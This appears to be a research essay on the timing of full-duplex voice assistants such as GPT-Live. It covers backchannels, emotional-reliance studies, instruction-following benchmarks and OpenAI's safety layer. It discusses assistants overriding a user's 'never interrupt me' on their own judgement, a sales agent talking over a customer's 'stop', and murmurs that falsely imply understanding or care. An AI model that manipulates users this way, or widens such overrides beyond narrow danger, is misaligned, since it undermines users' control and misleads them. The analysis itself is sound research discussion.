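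A model that starts speaking exactly when a complicated sentence ends has at least tracked the sentence, so good timing is some evidence of processing, but not of interest. Timing can mislead users about this even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive them. If a company tries several delays and keeps the one with the best ratings, it may be choosing the one that makes users feel closest to the assistant, without measuring closeness.

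People interpret a machine's delays socially, so a slow machine can seem thoughtful, but adding human sounds doesn't automatically make it seem more human. *Wait for It* (2026) tested ways of filling the delay before an AI character in virtual reality answered, and eighteen people rated how alive the character seemed. Thinking gestures earned an average of 4.22, and one participant said the hand gestures "made him more human-like". Spoken fillers averaged 3.44 and a spinning icon 3.39, no better than the 3.67 the character scored when nothing filled the delay.

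### What "mhmm" conveys

OpenAI says ChatGPT Voice uses phrases like "mhmm" and "got it" so that users know it is following along. A user could take "mhmm" to mean that her audio is arriving, that the assistant understands her, or that someone cares about what she is saying. Even when her audio is arriving, "mhmm" can mislead her about the other two.

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, tested an avatar whose "mhm" was unrelated to what the user was saying. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 each had three conversations with it, of about seven and a half minutes each, about stressful events in their distant past, their last week and their near future. While listening, the avatar kept still in one conversation, nodded in another, and both nodded and said "mhm" in the third. A timer triggered the nods and "mhm"s about every seven seconds while the user spoke, with some random variation,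 at a rate taken from recorded conversations between people.

The nods and "mhm" sounds made no significant difference to ratings of rapport, empathy or engagement. Fourteen people preferred nodding alone, 12 preferred the still avatar and 8 preferred nodding with the sound. Thirteen liked the "mhm", and one of them said it made the avatar seem to be "actually listening". Fifteen disliked it or had mixed feelings. One said it "wasn't honest feedback", and another felt constantly cut off. One participant praised the avatar for nodding "during key emotional moments", although the timer that triggered the nods didn't detect emotion.

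The study was too small to rule out modest effects. Gedeus and colleagues acknowledge that a better-timed "mhm" might also have helped more. All three versions gave sympathetic spoken replies, written by a language model that received an estimate of the user's emotion based on her face. These replies may have mattered much more than the murmurs.

Even this "mhm" accurately indicated that audio was arriving, because the timer ran only if the software had detected speech in the previous 1.4 seconds. If the microphone had failed, the sounds would have stopped. That is useful to someone talking to a device without a screen, who might otherwise stop to ask whether it is still there.

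"Mhmm" is a much less reliable sign of understanding from a model than from a person. People sometimes say it politely after losing track of a story, but a model can learn when people usually say it without following the story at all. The backchannel reward that Ohashi and colleagues used, for example, ignores what the user has just said. GPT-Live also passes hard questions to a larger model, so it could say "got it" before the larger model has received the question.

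A specific response is better evidence that the listener is following than a generic one. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) cites an experiment in which people told stories better when the listener's responses fitted the story than when they were generic. An "oh no" at the right point shows that the listener has recognised bad news. It also implies sympathy, so a machine that uses it suggests more about itself than it would with a generic response.

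Developers could test whether an assistant has understood the user when it says "got it" by stopping a sample of conversations just afterward and asking the assistant what the user wanted. In some of the recordings, they would mask an important word with noise. If the assistant said "got it" as often when it couldn't answer as when it could, it should ask the user a question in those cases instead. Users may also hear "got it" as approval. Research cited by Gedeus and colleagues suggests that men more often interpret backchannels as agreement, while women more often interpret them as attention.

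An "mhmm" from a current voice assistant is misleading as a sign that someone cares. A friend who listens for an hour gives up her time, and she may call the next day to see how things went. An assistant makes the sound because its training made that likely, and it would do so whether or not it felt anything like concern. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that perceived empathy is not evidence that a system understands emotion. Perceived empathy is even weaker evidence that the system has any emotion of its own.

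Users know they are talking to a machine, so this sound is less deceptive than it would be from a bored person. But knowing may not fully protect them. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites research in which synthetic speech gave a stronger impression of personhood than text did, even when people knew it was artificial.

Feeling listened to does no harm to someone planning dinner on the way home, even if the impression is misleading. The risk is greater for someone who talks to the assistant about her divorce every night and gradually stops phoning her brother.

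### The 2025 trial of text and voice

The largest experiment on this risk used an older kind of voice assistant. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

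The researchers found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but this doesn't rule out small ones. If the three modes had equal numbers of people, about 327 each, a simple comparison of two modes would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. In October 2025, Fang and colleagues replaced their March abstract, which had made claims about voice that the new one doesn't repeat, so older accounts of the trial may be out of date on this point.

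People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it. Natural timing could plausibly increase both trust and attraction, but the trial didn't test that.

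It couldn't have done so, because its voice mode was turn-based and couldn't murmur while the user talked. The neutral and engaging voices shared this limitation, so comparing them shows the effect of expressiveness more than of timing. Voice and text differ in timing but also in almost everything else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. In research by Folk and Dunn, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and those who used them more felt more isolated four months later. On a separate measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly reduce how connected people felt.

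Other evidence, however, suggests that not everyone who tries a companion chatbot becomes reliant on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Afterwards, 22 per cent of the chatbot group continued, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game group. But these people hadn't sought out a companion, and those who do are the most likely to become reliant.

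There is much less research on full-duplex voice. In March 2026, *Disclosure By Design* described clear gaps in what is known about how users perceive and experience it. TANDE tested murmurs in emotional conversations, but its users pressed a button to start and end each turn, and each conversation lasted only minutes. Neither that study nor the MIT and OpenAI trial can show whether months of conversation with a model like GPT-Live make people more reliant on it.

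### GPT-Live's results on emotional reliance

Before launch, OpenAI tested GPT-Live's replies for safety problems, including emotional reliance. On difficult prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, scored 0.88. OpenAI reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

If the scores are shares of acceptable replies, the share of unacceptable ones rose from 12 to 18 per cent. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of prompts. If the two sets of replies are independent, a difference that large would need about 270 prompts per model to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A smaller test could easily miss a real decline, so the result doesn't establish or rule out a problem.

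OpenAI chose the real prompts because its older voice models had handled them badly, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday performance. This selection should also have favoured the new model, GPT-Live, because some of the older models' failures will have been bad luck, and another model will tend to do better on the same prompts. GPT-Live's lower score is therefore slightly more worrying than it looks. However, GPT-Live did at least as well as its predecessor in every category on artificial prompts, which OpenAI wrote to cover rare and difficult cases. The real prompts often had longer histories and more ambiguous contexts than the artificial ones.

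Neither test can isolate an effect of timing. OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings, generated a response to each one and scored the response. If GPT-Live gave a sympathetic answer after 200 ms and its predecessor gave the same answer after two seconds, both would get the same score. An "mhmm" during the user's story would probably not appear in the scored response. The models also differ in their training and in what they say, so even a significant difference in scores could have come from the wording.

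More fundamentally, the test measures how a model responds to someone who may already rely on it. Finding out whether the model's timing made her reliant would require tracking how she changes over weeks or months. The test could find that every reply sensibly encouraged her to see her friends, even if the ease of the conversation kept her at home.

OpenAI has promised to monitor emotional reliance over the long term and says this work will build on its earlier research. That research included a study of about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode over three months and a survey of more than 4,000 users, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025). When OpenAI announced the monitoring, it didn't specify what it would measure or commit to publishing the results.

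Monitoring could usefully show that some users are becoming more reliant, but the cause would be hard to identify, because GPT-Live changed several things besides timing and people who talk to it for hours differ from those who don't. If OpenAI had given GPT-Live to users in random order, it could at least have measured the combined effect of the changes by comparing users who already had it with those still waiting.

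### Comfort, access and risk

Natural timing has clear benefits. People who can't easily type or read a screen gain the most from a voice assistant that works well, and one that waits through pauses especially helps people who stutter. Most users seem to like natural timing too. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. However, short-term preferences reflect more than timing.

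Comfort from a machine is also a real benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on a two-week experiment in which first-year students either texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, texted with another student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but only texting with another student reduced their loneliness.

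If good timing makes people feel heard, it could ease their loneliness and also give them a reason to keep coming back to the assistant instead of calling a friend. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. It also cites research in which lonely people who kept using such companions became more disconnected from the people around them. The title of *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar path from sustained AI companionship to less human interaction and then lower wellbeing.

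The Decoder argues that a system that sounds and responds more like a person will probably increase the risk of dependency. That is plausible, but the 2025 trial found no significant effect of voice, and nobody has yet shown that timing adds to the risk. It would be a mistake to make assistants clumsy on this evidence, because repeatedly interrupting people does certain harm and the benefit is uncertain.

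The case for human-like timing also varies by behaviour. Waiting while someone thinks is clearly useful and doesn't imply that the assistant cares about them. Fast replies save time, but cutting the delay from 400 to 200 ms saves very little and may do more to make the user feel close to the assistant. Murmurs of sympathy are the hardest to justify, since they save no time, many of the people in TANDE disliked them, and they imply a concern that the assistant may not have. A sensible default would be to wait while the user thinks, answer promptly, and murmur rarely, with an easy way to turn the murmurs off. Companion apps call for more caution than an assistant that mostly sets timers, because their users are more likely to be lonely and to talk about their feelings.

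### Separating timing from voice and content

To find out whether timing increases reliance, researchers would have to vary timing independently of everything else. They could build 16 versions of the same assistant, one for each combination of four features with two settings each, and randomly assign each person to one version.

| What varies | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Reply speed | About 0.25 s after the user finishes | About 1.25 s after |
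| Acknowledgements | "Mhmm" while the user talks | Silence |
| Voice | Expressive | Plain |
| Content | Warm, with questions about feelings | Friendly but matter-of-fact |

Every version would need to be equally good at recognising pauses. Otherwise the fast one would interrupt more, and the experiment would partly measure annoyance. The researchers should also record the delays users experience, since a slow network could turn a quarter-second delay into a full second.

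The researchers couldn't keep the words identical, because people who get faster replies may say different things and so hear different answers. Those differences would be part of the effect of timing. To separate them out, the researchers could run a short laboratory version of the study in which everyone tells the same story and hears the same scripted replies at different speeds. This version would show whether timing changes how close people feel to the assistant, but not whether they become reliant on it.

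The main experiment should last at least four months, the interval over which Folk and Dunn found their effects, and measure the same four outcomes as the 2025 trial. The researchers should also ask participants whether they found the assistant easy and comforting, to weigh any harm against the benefits. They would have to compare everyone they assigned to each version, including those who stopped using it. If fast replies increase reliance by making people talk for longer, comparing only people who talked for equal amounts of time would hide the effect. After the study ends, the researchers could check who keeps using the assistant without being asked.

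The experiment would have to be large, because even a small average effect could matter across so many users. If dependence scores follow a normal curve and the top 2.5 per cent of people have a serious problem, a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to about 3.1 per cent. That is more than 600,000 additional people for every 100 million users. The researchers would need about 3,100 people to finish the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a shift from any one of the four changes. They would need about 12,500 to detect whether two changes, such as fast replies and a warm voice, reinforce each other by the same amount. Few universities could recruit that many people, but a company with GPT-Live's audience could recruit them as volunteers.

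## Who sets the rules for speaking and staying quiet

A company that ran such an experiment could use the results to choose better defaults, but developers and users also shape an assistant's timing. OpenAI trains GPT-Live and publishes principles for its models. A developer who builds a language tutor or a booking line on GPT-Live adds instructions, and the person talking to it can ask it to be quiet.

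### Published principles

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

Before October 2026, the Spec treated spoken conversation mostly as a matter of style. When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version, it mentioned voice conversations alongside bullet points and code snippets, under the heading "Use appropriate style". One guideline was for the assistant to respond gracefully when users interrupted it, but it didn't cover the assistant interrupting users.

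In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance. The guideline on interruptions may have been removed too, but that would make little difference. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that guidelines are only weak defaults, which context can override, and that the chain of command is basically unchanged. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A voice assistant probably faces such a situation when a user is about to mix bleach with vinegar.

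The new passage most relevant to interruptions, though not about speech, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because that risks paternalism. It also says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to consequences she has overlooked. A warning about chlorine fits both parts because it informs the cleaner and leaves the decision to her. The passage adds that predicting a user's decision is not the same as the user making it, so a company can't treat its guess that users would be grateful for an interruption as consent.

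Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published comparable guidance on when a spoken assistant should interrupt or stay quiet. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. That approach would leave the timing of a warning largely to the model's judgement.

### What developers can set

In a turn-based interface, developers control timing mainly through numeric settings. Pydantic's *Turns and interruptions*, a guide to a software library that works with several companies' voice models, describes the common ones. A sensitivity setting controls how readily the detector treats sound as speech, and a silence duration sets the length of the silence timer. Another setting keeps a little sound from just before the detected speech, so that the model doesn't miss the first syllable. Developers can also switch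 to manual control, for instance by having the user hold down a button while talking. OpenAI's semantic mode has an "eagerness" setting instead of a fixed silence duration.

With GPT-Live, developers move most of this control into the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live*, they should remove their manual triggers for spoken turns because the model decides when to speak. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* recommends a template with one paragraph on backchannels and another on interruptions, both written in ordinary English.

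| What the developer wants | Turn-based interface | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| More patience with pauses | A longer silence duration | "Keep listening while the user pauses to think" |
| No reaction to background noise | Lower sensitivity | An instruction not to treat coughs, music or nearby talk as requests |
| Replies only when someone addresses the assistant | A button, or a separate filter | An instruction to respond to its name or topic and otherwise keep listening |
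| Fewer or more murmurs | Usually not available | A backchannel policy, from "none" to "very frequent" |
| Guaranteed silence | Not asking the model for a reply | Blocking the audio in the developer's own software |

A written prompt can express distinctions that a number can't. OpenAI's sample prompt for a fractions tutor specifies listening sounds that don't hint at whether the answer is correct, which would make a learner less likely to take "mhmm" as approval. Its sample prompt for a fitness coach calls for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute, about four to six times the rate in the human conversations that Züfle and colleagues used.

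But written instructions are less precise. OpenAI warns that instructions telling GPT-Live to yield "do not provide precise control over when it stops speaking", and that the model may keep talking briefly after an interruption. Instructions can also have side effects, so a developer who forbids all overlapping speech may lose the murmurs too. For selective interruptions, OpenAI suggests telling the model to interrupt "only when it materially improves the exchange", and gives major misunderstandings and tasks that are going off track as examples. A developer who wants warnings about physical danger would do better to ask for them explicitly.

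In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-learning company Speak reports that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less than earlier turn-based systems. This is some evidence that the model waits for people to finish speaking, but it is a customer's early result in a product announcement, and it doesn't show how well the model follows an instruction to change its timing.

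### Whether models follow instructions about timing

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on six other systems in *INSTRUCT-FD*. They generated 696 short conversations with synthetic voices, covering 29 kinds of situation, and made 912 test cases from them. Each case comes with one of five instructions. While the user is talking, the model may have to stay silent, give backchannels at certain moments, or interrupt if something specific happens, such as the user contradicting herself. While the model is talking, it may have to continue through a murmur or respond to a real interruption. Some conversations appear several times with different instructions, so a model can't pass every version by always behaving the same way.

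Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, judged each case from a transcript with a timestamp for every word. The table shows how often each system complied.

| System | Stay silent | Backchannel | Interrupt | Continue through a murmur | Respond to an interruption | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 72.4% | 50.0% | 5.8% | 71.7% | 86.3% | 64.4% |
| PersonaPlex | 66.7% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 35.8% | 47.0% |
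| Fun-Audio-Chat | 90.7% | 0% | 9.2% | 94.2% | 5.4% | 46.2% |
| MiniCPM-o | 59.6% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 97.5% | 5.4% | 36.4% |
| Moshi | 12.8% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 88.3% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| Freeze-Omni | 7.1% | 0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 9.6% | 10.7% |

Even these scores overstate how well models follow instructions, because a model may behave as instructed without being told to. Tang and colleagues therefore ran the same cases without the instruction and subtracted that pass rate. Fun-Audio-Chat stayed silent in 90.7 per cent of cases when told to, but in 92.9 per cent without the instruction. The instruction produced a statistically significant improvement in only four of the 30 combinations of system and instruction, the largest being Gemini's 42.5-point gain on backchannels. When told to interrupt, no system did so in more than 12 per cent of cases, which fits the experiment by Peng and colleagues, in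 which permission also failed.

In one kind of case, which closely resembles the bleach example, the user casually states a dangerously wrong belief and makes plans based on it. Gemini passed none of these cases when told to interrupt and 95.8 per cent when told to listen silently. When told to interrupt, it may still have corrected some users after they finished, since Tang and colleagues found that models often said the right thing too late, which counts as a failure. A warning two seconds late is still far better than none if the user hasn't opened the bottle yet.

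Gemini's other results suggest that it reacted mainly to silence. When the user said something like "hold on" and paused, Gemini gave a suitable acknowledgement in 91.7 per cent of cases if told to give backchannels, but stayed silent in only 8.3 per cent if told to stay silent. The instruction seems to have changed what Gemini said more than whether it spoke.

People found the task much easier. Eleven participants listened to the same conversations and, about every two seconds while the user was talking, chose what the assistant should do. They got 89.6 per cent of cases right. Instructions raised their accuracy by 38.6 points on staying silent and 36.5 on interrupting, compared with 3.5 and 0 for Gemini. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they only had to choose an action when prompted, whereas the models had to carry it out in real time. The judge also disagreed with human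 annotators in about one case in nine, so small differences between low scores are unreliable. Tang and colleagues didn't test GPT-Live, so OpenAI's promise that it stays quiet when asked still needs an independent check.

### The system that interrupts the assistant

GPT-Live also has a safety layer that works separately from the voice model. OpenAI says it checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. When it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer the model's reply, cut it off, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

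The safety layer mainly interrupts the assistant to keep the user from hearing something harmful, whereas an assistant that warns the cleaner interrupts her so that she hears something useful in time. The layer might stop an assistant that started to recommend adding vinegar to the bleach. If the assistant just stayed quiet, there would be no unsafe reply to stop.

Because the layer also checks the user's words, it could in principle respond to her plan with a safety message. But the risks OpenAI names in its launch tests are self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content, not household accidents. OpenAI also has monitors that can end a call over biological or chemical risks. If one of them wrongly flagged the cleaner as someone making a weapon, the call could end before she learned that the mixture was poisonous.

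Developers who use GPT-Live in their own products can add checks too. Their software can read the transcript as it arrives, block an action such as a booking, and send the model a corrective instruction. None of this can take back words the user has already heard. To stop unwanted words from being heard at all, the developer has to hold the audio until a check has finished. A half-second check would delay a reply from 200 ms to 700 ms, long enough to sound reluctant. That delay may be acceptable for a medical helpline, but it gives up much of the speed that full-duplex models offer.

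### "Never interrupt me"

Suppose the cleaner is tired of the assistant cutting her off and tells it, "Never interrupt me." Ten minutes later, she says she'll mix bleach with vinegar.

A warning at a completion point isn't an interruption, so while the bottles are still on the shelf, the assistant can warn her without disobeying her instruction.

The conflict becomes real if she is already pouring. Under the decision rule for cutting in, her request makes an interruption harder to justify, but harm that is seconds away can still outweigh it. She was probably asking for room to finish her sentences and wasn't thinking about poison gas. Mowshowitz welcomes the new Spec's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. The assistant should interrupt her in as few words as possible, then go back to following her request.

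One objection is that the assistant should obey "never" without exception, because users will stop trusting a control that it overrides on its own judgment. This is a good reason to keep the exception narrow and to tell the user about it. When she first gives the instruction, the assistant could answer, "Okay, unless you're about to get hurt." This takes two seconds and lets her refuse the exception. If she refuses and knows what she is giving up, the assistant should save its warnings for completion points, unless someone else is in danger, such as a child in the room.

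### A sales agent that keeps the floor

A company that sells broadband by telephone might tell its voice agent to keep talking until it has finished the offer. The agent should carry on when the customer says "mhmm", and it may have to read out a disclosure in full. The instruction becomes a problem when the agent talks over a customer who says "no, thanks" or "stop".

The chain of command normally puts developers' instructions above users', so it doesn't settle this in her favour. The value of human agency does support her, since it means models should strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's sample prompts also support her. Even the one for an aggressive debate partner, which raises objections while the user is still speaking, requires it to stop talking when the user says "stop" or "wait". However, developers can write something else instead of using these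 samples.

A human salesman who talks over a refusal feels some awkwardness, but a machine feels none, so the customer will nearly always give way first. She can hang up, but the customers who find that hardest are also the easiest to pressure.

A reasonable rule would let developers decide how readily an agent yields to murmurs and side remarks, but not let them override a clear request to stop. Training alone couldn't enforce this, because the developer's software plays the audio and could keep playing a queued sentence after the model has yielded. OpenAI would also need a rule about what developers may do with playback, and a way to check compliance. Other models may handle interruptions badly without being instructed to. In Instruct-FD, Fun-Audio-Chat and MiniCPM-o responded properly to only 5.4 per cent of real interruptions, even when told to.

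### A request for silence, then distress

A user tells a voice assistant, "Just listen for a while," then begins to cry as she talks about her brother's accident. She has asked the assistant to stay quiet, but her crying may mean she needs help.

The assistant should keep quiet here, because the case for speaking is much weaker than it was with the bleach. She may have asked for silence because she expected to cry. Waiting is unlikely to harm her, and the assistant could misread the sound of her voice, which is all it has to go on. Current systems may not reliably stay quiet even when instructed. When users in Instruct-FD paused during an emotional story, Gemini failed to stay silent in about a fifth of the cases where it had been told to.

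If she says she wants to die, the assistant can no longer decide whether to speak by her request alone. She asked for room to talk, and it would be cruel to take that to mean she wants no answer once she has finished. GPT-Live can show support as text, which helps because a helpline number on the screen doesn't break the silence and does little harm if she didn't need it. She won't see it if the phone is in her pocket, so the assistant can't rely on the screen alone. OpenAI has also adapted its helpline support for voice. Ending the call would probably be the worst response, since it would leave her alone just after she had asked someone to listen.

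It is harder to know when the request no longer applies. People rarely say that they now want a reply. They slow down, or sigh and leave a longer silence than before. *DuplexSpeechBench-IFEval* (Mathur and Manocha, 2026) presents a benchmark for implicit instructions of this general kind. Until models are good at recognising them, an assistant that has promised to listen should stay silent when unsure and wait for a clearer sign, such as "Are you still there?"
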